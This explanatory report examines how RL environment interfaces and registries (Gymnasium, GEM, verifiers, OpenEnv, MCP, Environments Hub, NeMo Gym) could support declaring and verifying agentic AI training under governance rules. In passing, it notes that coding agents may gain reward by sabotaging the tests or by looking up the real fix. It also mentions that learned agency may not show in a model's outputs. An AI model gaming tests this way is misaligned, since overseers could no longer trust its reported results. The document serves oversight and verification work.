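# Standard environment interfaces and registries as a basis for declaring agent training

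## Environments, agent training and what a declaration must establish

A reinforcement-learning environment is software in which a developer trains an AI model by giving it tasks, letting it act and scoring the result. For language models, this training began with mathematics and coding problems, whose answers a program can check, and has spread to simulated websites, spreadsheets and office software. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

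Environments also matter for AI governance, because some proposals would limit the kind of system that developers may build. A model that has practised thousands of multi-step tasks with tools differs from one that has only learned to answer questions. A regulator or treaty inspector who wanted to enforce a limit based on that difference would need to know which environments a developer had used. Many environments now share common programming interfaces, and some are listed on public hubs with names and version numbers, so part of the inspector's list may already exist, depending on how the training works.

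### One bug, from prompt to weight update

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. For example, *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the problem of software repair step by step for its own open training pipeline.

The model receives a bug report and the repository's files from before the bug was fixed. At each step it writes some reasoning and then one action, such as browsing folders, editing a file or running a command to start the tests. The action runs inside a container, a packaged operating system and set of files isolated from the rest of the machine. The model receives the output, including any error messages, and chooses its next action based on everything so far. This continues until the model submits its work or reaches a step limit.

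To grade the repair, a script applies the model's changes to the original repository and runs two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests reproduce the bug, so they failed before the repair and should pass after it. The "pass-to-pass" tests cover things that already worked and should still work. The reward is 1 if every test in both groups passes and 0 otherwise.

A model learns very little from a single score. Barber and Denain explain that algorithms such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compare a model's many attempts at the same task. If one attempt succeeds and another fails, the update shifts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, towards the successful one. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing. Several of their interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

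In practice, a training run splits this work among several programs. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 106 billion parameters and published the code and environments. An inference service runs the current model to produce attempts, and a trainer computes new weights from the scored attempts. An orchestrator passes the attempts to the trainer and the new weights to the inference service. To keep the chips busy, the inference service doesn't wait for the trainer, so the weights can change during an attempt and several successive versions of the model may each produce part of it. The orchestrator also discards attempts at tasks that the model always solves or always fails. Both practices are sensible engineering, but they make it harder to determine later which environments shaped which model. For example, a task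 may run many times without contributing to an update.

The *environment* is the software that presents tasks, carries out the model's actions and returns observations, usually with a score. A *task* is one problem within the environment, such as the single bug in the example, and consists of a starting state or prompt and a way to grade the outcome. The *harness* is the code that connects the model to its tools, manages its context (the text it is given) and runs it for one or more turns. A *rollout* is the record of one attempt, including its observations, actions and reward. The *reward function* turns an attempt into a score. For the bug it is a set of tests, but for other tasks it may be another model that grades the work. The *trainer* is the program that collects rollouts and updates the model's weights.

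*Agentic training*, the kind that a tool-only rule would restrict, rewards a model for acting over several steps with tools. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, contrasts this with older methods such as tuning a chatbot on people's preferences, where the model writes one answer and receives one score. The survey treats the older kind of training as a degenerate decision process with a horizon of T = 1, meaning that there is only one move. In agentic training, each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place, and the model sees only part of that situation. Training on bug repair is clearly agentic. A maths problem with a single call to a calculator is harder to classify, and the rule's own text must settle such cases because a list of environments cannot.

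### What one entry in a list means

Even with a clear rule, it is not obvious what a developer should declare, because Barber and Denain report that the industry has no fixed usage of "environment". In the older theory of reinforcement learning, an environment includes the reward function and all possible starting states, and a task is a single starting state. Some builders today use the word for a single container with one task, and others for a collection of containers with many tasks. The number of tasks per environment also varies by subject. A clone of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, whereas coding environments more often hold one task each, since preparing a repository takes little effort. Most maths problems need no environment, because the model uses no tools.

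This has consequences for anyone who counts. Song and colleagues drew on four public collections of software tasks, and gave their sizes as follows.

| Collection | Tasks | Container images | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 2,438 | 11 |
| SWE-rebench | 6,542 | 6,542 | 1,429 |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,578 | 10 |
| SWE-smith | 14,103 | 114 | 114 |

A developer who used all four could honestly declare 4 environments, 13,672 (the container images) or 27,661 (the tasks), so an inspector would learn nothing by comparing the lengths of two developers' lists. A coarse entry such as "SWE-smith" would also not show whether somebody had swapped the tasks inside it.

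The name of a task also doesn't reveal the conditions under which the model practised it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, describes a bug-repair environment with no network access and recommends filtering commands, because an unrestricted agent will try dangerous ones and may "win" by sabotaging the tests. Song and colleagues left the network on so that the model could install packages, but disabled two commands that could have shown it the real fix in the repository's history. The two environments could contain the same bug and still differ in the ways a model could cheat.

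The word "used" is also ambiguous, because developers run environments not only for reinforcement learning but also to measure a finished model and to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate transcripts of successful attempts without receiving any reward itself. Song and colleagues, for example, had two other companies' models attempt the tasks, filtered the transcripts and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, rose from under 10% to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4%. A declaration that covered only the reinforcement-learning stage would have missed the stage that produced most of the improvement. Sellers of environments can't always supply this information either. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how far customers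 used the product for one purpose or the other.

### Why a tool-only rule needs evidence about training

Two proposals would confine AI to tools in rather different ways. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger is greatest when a system combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and wants developers to build "Tool AI" that does not combine all three. He proposes hard caps on computation, safety regulation and strict liability for systems that have all three properties, with safe harbours for weak, narrow or passive ones. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates the probability that an answer is true. They divide agency into affordances (the ability to act on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence; their design eliminates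 goal-directedness and sharply narrows affordances. A rule against agentic training would build on either proposal by turning a view about what AI should be into a standard that an inspector could check a training run against.

There are practical and theoretical reasons to examine how a model was trained rather than only test the finished model. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, so passive behaviour during a test offers little reassurance. According to Bengio and colleagues (2025), a model that has only learned the patterns of human text is not goal-directed, and it typically becomes so through later tuning, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a formal safety argument on "consequence-invariant"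 training, in which nothing rewards the model for what happens after somebody uses its predictions. This condition excludes reinforcement learning whose rewards instil a preference about future states of the world. They add that learned agency may not show in a system's stated outputs. If they are right, no set of test questions could establish that a model meets the condition, and an inspector would have to know how the developer trained it.

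A record showing no agent training does not establish that a model won't be used as an agent. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that even an untuned language model will serve as an agent if the surrounding software keeps giving it goals and carrying out its suggestions. A tool-only rule therefore needs evidence about both the model's training and the software built around it, and a list of environments can supply only the evidence about training.

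### Declaration, correctness and completeness

Arms control has a standard arrangement for such evidence: one side states what it has done and the other side checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, apply it to AI. A "Prover", which may be a company or a state, declares its large computing clusters and what it did with them, including model weights, training data and training code. It does so through technology meant to keep those secrets from leaking. A "Verifier" then has four things to establish:

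- that the declared uses really took place as the Prover described them;
- that those uses comply with the rules;
- that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
- that the Prover has no large undeclared clusters.

If all four hold, every large use of AI computing complies. The whole arrangement is about as weak as its weakest check, because a cheat will go where detection is least likely.

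Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model in 300 environments. The declaration is *correct* if the developer used those 300 as described, and *complete* if it used no others that the rule required it to declare. Establishing one does not establish the other. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* recounts how nuclear inspections centred on declared facilities until 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear activities exposed the flaw in that approach. Over the next two years, the governing bodies of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reaffirmed its duty to verify the absence of undeclared material as well as the proper use of what states had declared. The IAEA has acknowledged that its earlier safeguards had "limited capability" to deal with completeness.

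For AI, the leading idea for checking completeness is to account for the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a register of what its chips did, lets a verifier check the register, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. That can work when a violation would take a huge amount of computing, like training a frontier model from scratch, but training on a single environment takes far less. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning, and a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. On those figures, a hidden environment with 100 tasks would cost $240,000 to train on, or a little over a thousandth of one percent of the budget. Both numbers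 are rough, but no plausible correction would make such an environment detectable by counting chip-hours.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They define large-scale work as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and say their methods could cover a rule on 90% of a frontier model's training data but not necessarily a rule on all of it. Entire training runs can be smaller than that scale. Senghaas and colleagues started from a base model that another company had released and ran their reinforcement learning on at most 512 chips. A rule on agentic training would have to cover work of that size, so it would depend more on the list of environments and the records behind it than a rule on giant training runs would.

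Four questions decide how much weight the list can bear:

1. Can an inspector obtain a list of a developer's environments, in units that mean the same thing from one developer to the next?
2. Can the list tie each entry to the exact version in which the model practised, with its tasks, tools and reward function?
3. Can the inspector check an entry against the training run, for instance by re-running part of the training?
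4. Can the inspector find environments that the developer left off, including those that it built in-house and never published?

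## What the common interfaces show an inspector

An interface specifies which functions an environment offers, what each one accepts and what each one returns. An inspector who knows the interface can run an unfamiliar environment without first reading its code, although how much they learn from running it varies considerably between interfaces.

Two invented environments, a quiz and a shell task, illustrate the comparison. In the quiz, the model reads "What is 37 + 37?", writes one reply, and earns a reward of 1 if the reply is 74 and 0 if it isn't. In the shell task, the model reads "The web server on this machine won't start. Repair it." It may then type up to fifty commands, one at a time, seeing the output of each, and it earns 1 if a test script can load a page at the end. A rule against agentic training would presumably permit the quiz and forbid the shell task. But the model receives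 text and produces text in both, and the oldest of the interfaces records little more than that.

### Gymnasium's two calls

OpenAI released Gym in 2016 as a common interface for research on programs that play games and control simulated robots, and Gymnasium is its maintained successor. *Gymnasium* (Kwiatkowski, Towers and colleagues, 2024) defines an environment mainly by two calls and two descriptions. The call `reset` puts the environment into a starting state and returns the first observation, which begins an episode (one run from start to finish). The call `step` carries out one action, and only `step` can move the environment forward. The two descriptions are the observation space, which covers the observations the environment can return, and the action space, which covers the actions it accepts.

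Each `step` returns five values:

- the new observation;
- the reward, a number;
- `terminated`, which is true if the episode has reached an end of its own, such as success or failure;
- `truncated`, which is true if the episode has run out of time;
- `info`, a container for anything else the builder wants to pass on.

An inspector can learn a lot from the two spaces of an older environment. In Cartpole, where a program balances a pole on a moving cart, the action space holds two integers, one for pushing left and one for pushing right, so an inspector can list every action the program can take. But Gymnasium also has a space called `Text`, for strings, and both the quiz and the shell task would use it for observations and actions. A string can hold "74" or a command that wipes the disk, so the action space no longer shows what the model can do.

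A Gymnasium environment corresponds roughly to a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of an agent acting in a situation it sees only in part. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. A POMDP is a tuple of seven parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, μ), where T stands for the transitions between states, not the length of an episode.

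| Part | Meaning | In the quiz | In the shell task |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | question open, or answered | every condition the machine's files and processes can be in |
| A | the available actions | any string | any string |
| T(s, a) | the probabilities of the next state s′ | always "answered" | whatever the command does to the machine |
| R(s, a, s′) | the reward | 1 if the reply is 74 | 1 if the page loads at the end |
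| Ω | the possible observations | any string | any string |
| O(s) | the observation that a state produces | the question | the output on the screen |
| μ | the probabilities of the starting state | which sum comes up | which fault the machine has |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues map the calls onto these parts. `reset` draws a state s from μ and returns an observation from O(s). `step` takes an action a, draws the next state s′ from T(s, a), and returns an observation from O(s′) together with the reward R(s, a, s′). The two spaces are A and Ω, the only rows in which the quiz and the shell task agree. An inspector can sample the other five parts through the two calls but can't read them directly.

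Gymnasium has an alternative interface, `FuncEnv`, with separate functions for the starting state, the observation, the transition, the reward and the end of the episode. An inspector could call the reward function of such an environment on any state and see what reward it returns. The standard interface, however, is still the class with `reset` and `step`.

The fifty-step limit is also hard to find. Gymnasium normally enforces a time limit through a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment, where any user can set the number of steps. Another developer could run the same shell task with a limit of five or five hundred. How an episode ends also affects training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, a driver loses nothing by crashing just past the line, because no reward can follow. If it counts as truncation,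 the algorithm estimates the reward the driver would have received by continuing, so the driver learns to cross the line able to keep racing. An inspector has to play an episode to its end to see which flag the environment sets.

The obvious way to tell the two examples apart is to play them. The inspector calls `reset`, sends one reply and checks the flags. The quiz immediately returns `terminated` as true, and the shell task normally doesn't. This test takes almost no effort and would work for most environments written in the usual way. Its weakness is that the builder decides what counts as one step.

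### What counts as a step

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applies the Gym interface to language models. The open-source library (General Experience Maker) keeps `reset`, `step` and the five return values. The paper also describes three ways developers divide a model's work into actions, and the choice changes the length of both examples.

| One action is | Quiz | Shell task |
|---|---|---|
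| one token (a word or piece of a word) | as many steps as the reply has tokens | thousands of steps |
| one reply by the model | 1 step | up to 50 steps |
| the whole interaction | 1 step | 1 step |

Treating the whole interaction as one action is ordinary practice, though it may look like a way to evade a rule. GRPO, the algorithm that compares many attempts at the same task, suits problems with a single step. To use it on longer tasks, developers join all the turns into one long action and exclude the tools' output when calculating the update. Liu and colleagues cite half a dozen projects that did this. They object to it because it gives every turn the same credit for the final result.

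In theoretical work, a one-step horizon usually marks training as non-agentic, but under this convention the shell task also has a one-step horizon. A legal definition should therefore count the turns in which the model called a tool and received a result, regardless of what the trainer's formulas treat as an action.

An inspector can't reliably count episodes by counting calls to `reset`. GEM runs many copies of an environment in parallel and restarts each copy automatically when its episode ends. The training program calls `reset` once at the beginning and only `step` after that, so a log with a single `reset` call may cover thousands of episodes.

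In GEM, an environment is a task combined with an optional set of tools, which are wrappers that a developer can put around any task. Adding a Python tool turns a single-turn maths problem into a multi-turn task. Liu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics with and without Python. Training without the tool raised the model's score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, from 10.0 to 16.7, while training with it raised the score from 6.7 to 30.0. These scores depend on the grading code, so they are comparable only with each other. Still, they show that the wrapper can matter as much as the problems, and a declaration that named only the maths problems would omit it.

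Some of what shapes an agent's behaviour is outside the environment. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had a model guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, with a hint after each guess about whether the number was larger or smaller. They varied the discount factor, a trainer setting that makes later rewards worth less. With stronger discounting, the model moved towards the best strategy, which is to halve the range each time and takes about 5.6 guesses. Two developers could therefore truthfully declare the same version of the same game and still have trained different habits.

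### Datasets, harnesses and rubrics in verifiers

Prime Intellect, the company that trained INTELLECT-3, maintains a library called verifiers for building language-model environments. Prime Intellect's *The Environment Model* describes the library's older design, in which an environment is a Python package with a dataset of prompts, a harness and a rubric (a set of reward functions). Training software loads the package by calling one function, `load_environment()`. An inspector can call the same function and examine the object it returns.

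An inspector can learn much more from that object than from a Gymnasium environment. A builder would normally write the quiz as a `SingleTurnEnv` and the shell task as a `StatefulToolEnv`, the class for tools that depend on something that persists between calls, such as a running machine. The object also contains the tools, a turn limit called `max_turns`, and the reward functions with their weights. An inspector could tell the two examples apart in a minute if the builder had followed the conventions.

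`SingleTurnEnv` is the multi-turn class with `max_turns` set to 1, and rLLM, another training library, defines its single-turn class in the same way. According to NVIDIA's *Multi-Step Environment*, NeMo Gym uses the same steps to prepare data, collect rollouts and train in single-step and multi-step environments, and only the tools and the grading become more complex. A developer who has trained a model to answer questions can therefore train it to act with tools by changing a number and adding some functions, without changing format.

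The fields also need careful reading. A `max_turns` of 50 is only an upper limit. The builder can add other stopping conditions in code, and the standard tool environment stops as soon as the model replies without calling a tool. The weights may be 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for tidy formatting, but they don't show how large a number each function can return. If a rubric uses another language model to score answers, even the source code won't show what score a given answer would receive.

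In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1* announced a rewrite that splits up this design, separating the *taskset* (the data, tools and scoring) from the harness and the *runtime* (where the harness runs, such as a container). By then, the company had moved all its internal environments to the new format. Prime Intellect's *Environments* marks the old format as deprecated and due for removal.

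The sample taskset in the announcement is an arithmetic quiz with a hundred questions of the form "What is 37 + 37?" and a reward for an exact match. It can run with the "null" harness, which has no tools, or inside Kimi Code, a full coding agent. The questions and scoring are the same in both cases, and the score depends only on the last reply. An inspector who read the whole taskset would find harmless sums but would not know whether the model had practised mental arithmetic or the use of a coding agent.

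The missing fact is in the run's configuration, where the developer names a taskset and a harness. One of Prime Intellect's examples pairs Terminal-Bench 2 with version 0.116.0 of OpenAI's Codex. Prime Intellect also lets users choose the harness and runtime with command-line options, so the choice may not appear in any file distributed with the tasks. A declaration of a verifiers environment should therefore list the taskset and harness together, because the taskset alone doesn't show what tools the agent had.

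In the older design of the verifiers library, "environment" meant the whole package of dataset, harness and rubric. Prime Intellect now uses the word for the control flow between agents, meaning how many work on a task, in what order, and how their results are judged. A developer asked to declare "all verifiers environments" would therefore have listed different things before and after the rewrite.

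### OpenEnv puts the environment behind a network address

Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, launched OpenEnv in October 2025. In *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025), Hugging Face promised environments that developers could use for both training and deployment, and a website where visitors could inspect each environment's tools and observations. A committee that includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Prime Intellect now steers the project, though its developers still call it experimental and warn that its interfaces may change.

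An OpenEnv environment usually runs as a server in a container. The trainer connects over a network and calls `reset` and `step`, plus `state`, which returns an episode identifier and the number of steps so far. Each observation includes the reward and a single `done` flag. Unlike Gymnasium, OpenEnv doesn't distinguish between finishing and running out of time unless the builder adds that distinction.

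These interfaces are useful to an inspector because a running server can supply its own description. OpenEnv's *Core API* includes a schema, which lists the fields of actions, observations and state, and a metadata record, which contains a name, a description and, optionally, a version and author. The quiz's schema might show an action with a text field called `answer`, and the shell task's might show one called `command`. These names are useful hints, but the builder chooses them, and a field called `answer` could equally well carry a shell command. The metadata record has no standard field for a turn limit or a reward range.

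The turn limit is often set outside the container. In OpenEnv's sample training loop, the trainer's code stops asking the model for actions after a set number of turns. An inspector with a complete copy of the shell task could therefore search all of it without finding the fifty-turn limit.

Rewards are easier to trace, at least in principle. OpenEnv's *Concepts* states the rule that the environment computes the reward, using a rubric that training software can also examine. But the reward an environment returns may not be the one used to train the model. OpenEnv's recipe for TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, has the developer write a wrapper and a reward function for the trainer. A developer who adds a bonus for speed there changes what the model learns without changing the environment, so the inspector needs the training script as well as the container.

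Tasks can also be hard to list. Recent versions of OpenEnv can list the tasks in environments built on a dataset, but other environments generate each task from a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. Prime Intellect's connector for OpenEnv treats the seeds as the dataset, according to Verifiers' *OpenEnvEnv*. An inspector can then list every seed, but still has to start the environment with each one to see what the model faced.

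### MCP lists tools and defines no reward

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented the protocol as an open standard for connecting AI assistants to the places where people keep their data, such as business software and document stores. The protocol was designed for that purpose rather than for training.

The protocol has two central requests for tools. A client (the program that acts for the model) sends `tools/list` to get a list of the tools a server offers. Each entry gives a name, usually a plain-language description, and an input schema that specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The client sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and arguments, and receives a result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the current specification, contains nothing about rewards, episodes or resets. To turn a tool server into a training environment,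 somebody has to add tasks, a way to restore the starting state, and a reward function, none of which the protocol defines.

Most tool servers probably have nothing to do with training, so a list of them is not a list of training environments. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. The design company Figma, for instance, runs a server that lets agents place their output on a customer's canvas. A developer could train a model against that server or a copy of it, and the tool list would be the same one a paying customer sees.

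MCP does show the tools, and these clearly distinguish the two examples. The quiz needs no tool server, or has one with an empty tool list, which the specification allows. The shell task might offer `open_shell`, which starts a machine and returns an identifier, and `run_command`, which takes the identifier and a command. An inspector who sees those two entries knows that the model could act on a computer and that one call builds on another.

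The identifier is a by-product of the protocol's version of 28 July 2026, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records as having abolished sessions. Previously, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, a client and server opened each connection with a handshake and kept a session until it closed, so a server could keep track of a shell without declaring it in any schema. Now a server that needs to store state should return a handle, such as a shopping-basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. This makes lasting state easier for a human reader to see, but software can't detect it reliably because the protocol treats a handle as an ordinary string.

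The end of sessions also partly resolves the old concern that the tool list might change while a model is working. Under the current rules, the list must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. A conforming server therefore can't reveal a new tool just because the model has called the right one before it. The list may still change over time, though, and may depend on the client's credentials. During a long shell task, it could change between the tenth turn and the fortieth, and a client may go on using a stored copy for a while (the specification's example suggests five minutes). An inspector who logs in with a visitor's credentials can also receive a shorter list than the trainer did, without anybody breaking the rules. The best evidence is therefore a copy of the list that the training client received, saved at the time.

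The July version also puts the tool's name in a header on requests sent over the web, outside the body of the message. A gateway inside a developer's cluster could therefore count calls to `run_command` without reading what the model typed, which would suit a developer who wants to keep its data secret. This method would miss calls that don't cross a network. OpenEnv advises developers whose tools are local Python functions to skip MCP and pass the functions directly to the trainer.

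These details should hold for a few months. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets out a plan to release the next version on 30 March 2027 and later ones every six months. A regulation that copied the present field names would soon be out of date.

### One general tool undoes the separation

The builder of the shell task could replace both tools with a single one, `run_code`, which takes a string of Python and returns whatever it prints. Fifty calls to `run_code` can repair a web server just as well as fifty shell commands. If the quiz gets the same tool so that the model can check its addition, the two tool lists are identical, including the description and the input schema. Yet the model in the quiz computes 37 + 37 in a single call and answers, while the model in the shell task reads log files, edits a configuration and restarts services. The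 two cases differ in the prompt, the machine behind the tool and what the model did, none of which MCP describes.

Developers can have innocent reasons for giving an agent one general tool, since it is simpler to build than thirty special ones and models already write code well. GEM's Python tool is an example, and the introductory example in OpenEnv's documentation is an action with one string field called `code`. Inspectors can expect to see such tools often, probably most often in the environments that train the most capable agents.

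MCP lets builders attach annotations about a tool's behaviour, but under the specification, clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An inspector has at least as much reason for caution. A tool list is good evidence that a model had a named ability, such as sending email, but poor evidence that it lacked one, because a single tool like `run_code` can let the model send email and do nearly everything else a computer can do.

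### The same server for training and for customers

OpenEnv combines the two kinds of interface, and an inspector who connects to a live server would see both. The trainer controls the environment through `reset`, `step` and `state`, while the model interacts with it through MCP tools. During training, `step` carries each tool call as a `CallToolAction` and each request for the tool list as a `ListToolsAction`, so the trainer can count the calls, attach rewards and end the episode. To keep the two interfaces separate, OpenEnv doesn't let a builder name a tool `reset` or `step`.

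OpenEnv's *Simulation vs Production Mode* describes two ways to run such a server. In *simulation mode*, the default, the server offers web routes for the tools and for the three control calls, `reset`, `step` and `state`. In *production mode*, it drops the control routes, and clients call the tools directly. The environment stays the same, so a developer can train a model to repair web servers by running the shell task in simulation mode, and can offer customers a repair service by running it in production mode.

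A server in production mode may still be used for training, so the mode can't establish that the server is a product and needs no declaration. According to OpenEnv's documentation, production mode removes the control routes from the ordinary web interface but leaves open the WebSocket connection, which also carries `reset` and `step` messages. Operators who don't want outsiders to use that connection have to block it themselves. The server can then look like a plain product from outside while still running training episodes for someone with access to the internal network.

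In simulation mode, a client can also call the tools directly, and those calls bypass the reward, the step count and the end of the episode. The counter that `state` returns may therefore read 3 after a model has made 300 tool calls. An inspector should not treat it as a record of all tool use, because it counts only what passed through `step`.

The tools can also differ between modes. A builder can register a tool for only one mode, and OpenEnv's example registers `score_candidate` for simulation and `lookup_docs` for production. An inspector who saves the tool list from the production server may therefore include a tool that the model never had in training and miss one that it used regularly. They would need to request the list in simulation mode, preferably from the servers used for training.

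All of this applies only to environments that use MCP, which are still a small minority within OpenEnv. The project's documentation names three, including one for financial questions and one for calendars. Most of the others, such as those for chess, Wordle and web browsing, define their own actions. A proposal to make MCP the standard for everything a model does in OpenEnv is still under review. If it is adopted, inspectors will be able to request a tool list from every OpenEnv environment in the same way, but the problem of `run_code` will remain.

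### What an inspector can read, and where

If a developer hands over a working copy of each environment, but no source code or rollouts, the inspector can learn the information in the middle column.

| Fact | What the interface shows | What needs source code or rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Names, descriptions and input schemas in MCP; the tool functions in the older verifiers design | What a general tool such as `run_code` can reach; tools that belong to the harness; tools registered for another mode |
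| Turn limit | `max_turns` in the older verifiers design; the time-limit wrapper in Gymnasium, if attached; nothing standard in OpenEnv or MCP | Limits in the trainer's code, extra stopping conditions, and the number of turns the model really took |
| Reward range | Only that the reward is a number, plus the weights in verifiers; MCP has no reward | The reward functions and any change the trainer makes; rollouts show only the rewards that occurred |
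| End of the episode | `terminated` and `truncated` in Gymnasium and GEM; `done` in OpenEnv; nothing in MCP | The conditions that set the flags, and whether one step contains a whole interaction |
| Memory between actions | Hints: a stateful class in verifiers, or a handle among a tool's arguments in MCP | What actually persists on the machine |
| Tasks | The dataset in verifiers; a task list in some OpenEnv environments | Tasks that the environment generates from seeds |
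| Harness | Part of the package in the older verifiers design; separate from the taskset since July 2026 | The configuration of the training run |

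## Building the list from registries and manifests

Reading an environment's interface is of limited use to an inspector who doesn't know which environments a developer has. Programmers usually keep track of software with a registry, an index that maps names and versions to programs, and with manifests, structured files that each describe one program. If every environment had a registry entry and a full manifest, a developer could produce much of a declaration by exporting a file. Several registries now cover environments or tool servers, but they were designed to help people find and install software, so they record what users need to know.

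### A registry that disappears when the program stops

Gymnasium's source code implements its registry as a Python dictionary, a lookup table in the memory of a running program, not as a public list. When the program imports a package of environments, the package adds an entry for each one under a name such as `lab/ShellRepair-v2` (the namespace and version number are optional). The program can then call `make` with that name, and Gymnasium finds the code and builds the environment. The table is lost when the program ends, and another program on the same machine may have a different one.

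Each entry records where the code is, the maximum number of steps, any wrappers and extra arguments, and whether the environment can behave differently even with the same seed and actions. It can also hold a reward threshold, the score at which the builder considers the environment learned. Gymnasium's *Register and Make* documents a call that prints every entry, so an inspector with access to a training program could get a list in seconds.

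That list would include every environment that any imported package had registered, even if the model never trained on it. It could also omit environments the model did train on, because `make` accepts unregistered specifications and a program can build an environment directly from its code without calling `make`. If two packages register the same name, the later entry replaces the earlier one, and Gymnasium only logs a warning.

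A log of the environments that the trainer started would be more useful to the inspector than the table. Gymnasium attaches a specification to each environment that `make` builds, and it can convert the specification to JSON, a standard text format. A developer could create the log by saving this JSON each time the trainer called `make`. The conversion fails if the specification contains a function rather than the function's text address, so the developer would have to record those entries some other way.

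### Who may publish, and under what name

The MCP Registry is a public list of tool servers, but it stores none of their code. Each entry is a file called `server.json`, which, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, contains the server's name, where to find it (a downloadable package or a web address), how to start it, and details that help people search, such as a description. Anyone may publish an entry if the public can install or reach the server.

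The registry checks who owns a name. Publishers must prove they control the domain example.com to publish under `com.example`, and they need the matching GitHub account to publish under `io.github.username`. An inspector can therefore be fairly confident that a server listed under a company's domain came from that company. The rest of the entry is what the Model Context Protocol project called "self-reported information" when it launched the registry in September 2025.

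The registry doesn't accept private servers, such as those on a company's internal network, and its maintainers recommend that owners of private servers run their own registry. A tool server that a developer built for training would normally be on an internal network. However, the maintainers publish a specification for how a registry should answer requests, and private registries can follow it. If a developer's internal registry followed the specification, an inspector could query it with ordinary software.

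Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) announced a public home for environments, which it said had been "fragmented, closed, and hard to share". Prime Intellect's *Overview* describes the hub as a Python package registry, so an inspector could install and run any public entry. But new environments are private by default. A private environment doesn't appear in searches, and only the owner's organisation and invited collaborators can see it, although the organisation can still train on it.

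OpenEnv's hub is part of Hugging Face's website, where each environment runs as a Space, a small hosted application. A builder uploads an environment with the command `openenv push` and can use the `--private` option to avoid sharing it.

NVIDIA maintains the catalogue of NeMo Gym, its library of environments, together with the library's code, so an outsider must get a code change accepted to add an entry to NVIDIA's copy. NVIDIA invites such contributions in its *Overview*. In January 2026, a reviewer in NVIDIA's repository asked the contributor of a theorem-proving environment for an example training run. A developer can also add environments to its own copy of the library, and NVIDIA would have no reason to know about them.

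Names are less reliable in Harbor, a framework from the team behind the Terminal-Bench benchmark. According to Harbor's *Publishing a dataset*, a user signs in with a GitHub account and can publish to any organisation they own on the registry. If the organisation doesn't exist yet, Harbor creates it. Harbor's *Core Concepts* recommends that people who convert an existing benchmark use the name of the benchmark's owner, as in `openai/mmmlu`. An entry that begins with `openai/` may therefore come from somebody with no connection to OpenAI.

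### Checks on entry

Most registries check whether the software works, if they check anything. The MCP Registry validates the format of an entry and leaves security scanning to the sites that host the packages and to the marketplaces that reuse its data. Its maintainers can remove spam and malicious servers after they are listed.

The Environments Hub runs three automatic tests whenever a builder uploads an environment. It checks code style, loads the environment, and has a model attempt a few tasks to see whether the rollouts finish. The builder can choose the model, the number of attempts and the settings. Prime Intellect's example uses five tasks with two attempts each and sets the difficulty to "easy". A pass shows that the environment runs with those settings, but a developer may train with different ones.

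OpenEnv builders can run `openenv validate` to check an environment's configuration. Automatic validation of everything on the hub was still a plan in June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026). *RFC008 Environment auto validation*, the plan by zkwentz, jspisak and Darktex, says that rapid growth has made it hard to tell which environments are good enough to train on. It proposes, among other things, that each environment specify how much processing power, memory and storage a task needs, and that the hub periodically train a known model on the environment for about 500 steps to see whether the model gets a useful signal. The training test would also interest an inspector, because it would show that an environment is suitable for training, whatever its builder called it.

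NeMo Gym's check is the most relevant to a declaration because it tests part of the manifest. NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.environment.onboarding* describes a procedure that loads the scoring code and runs it on prepared cases, using the reward range and degree of randomness declared in the manifest. If the manifest gives a range of 0 to 1 and the code returns 5, the builder should find out. NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.cli.env* also lists a `publish` command, which runs checks on the builder's own machine and confirms that the catalogue includes the environment. A developer could run all of these checks on an environment it never shows to anyone else and give an inspector the results.

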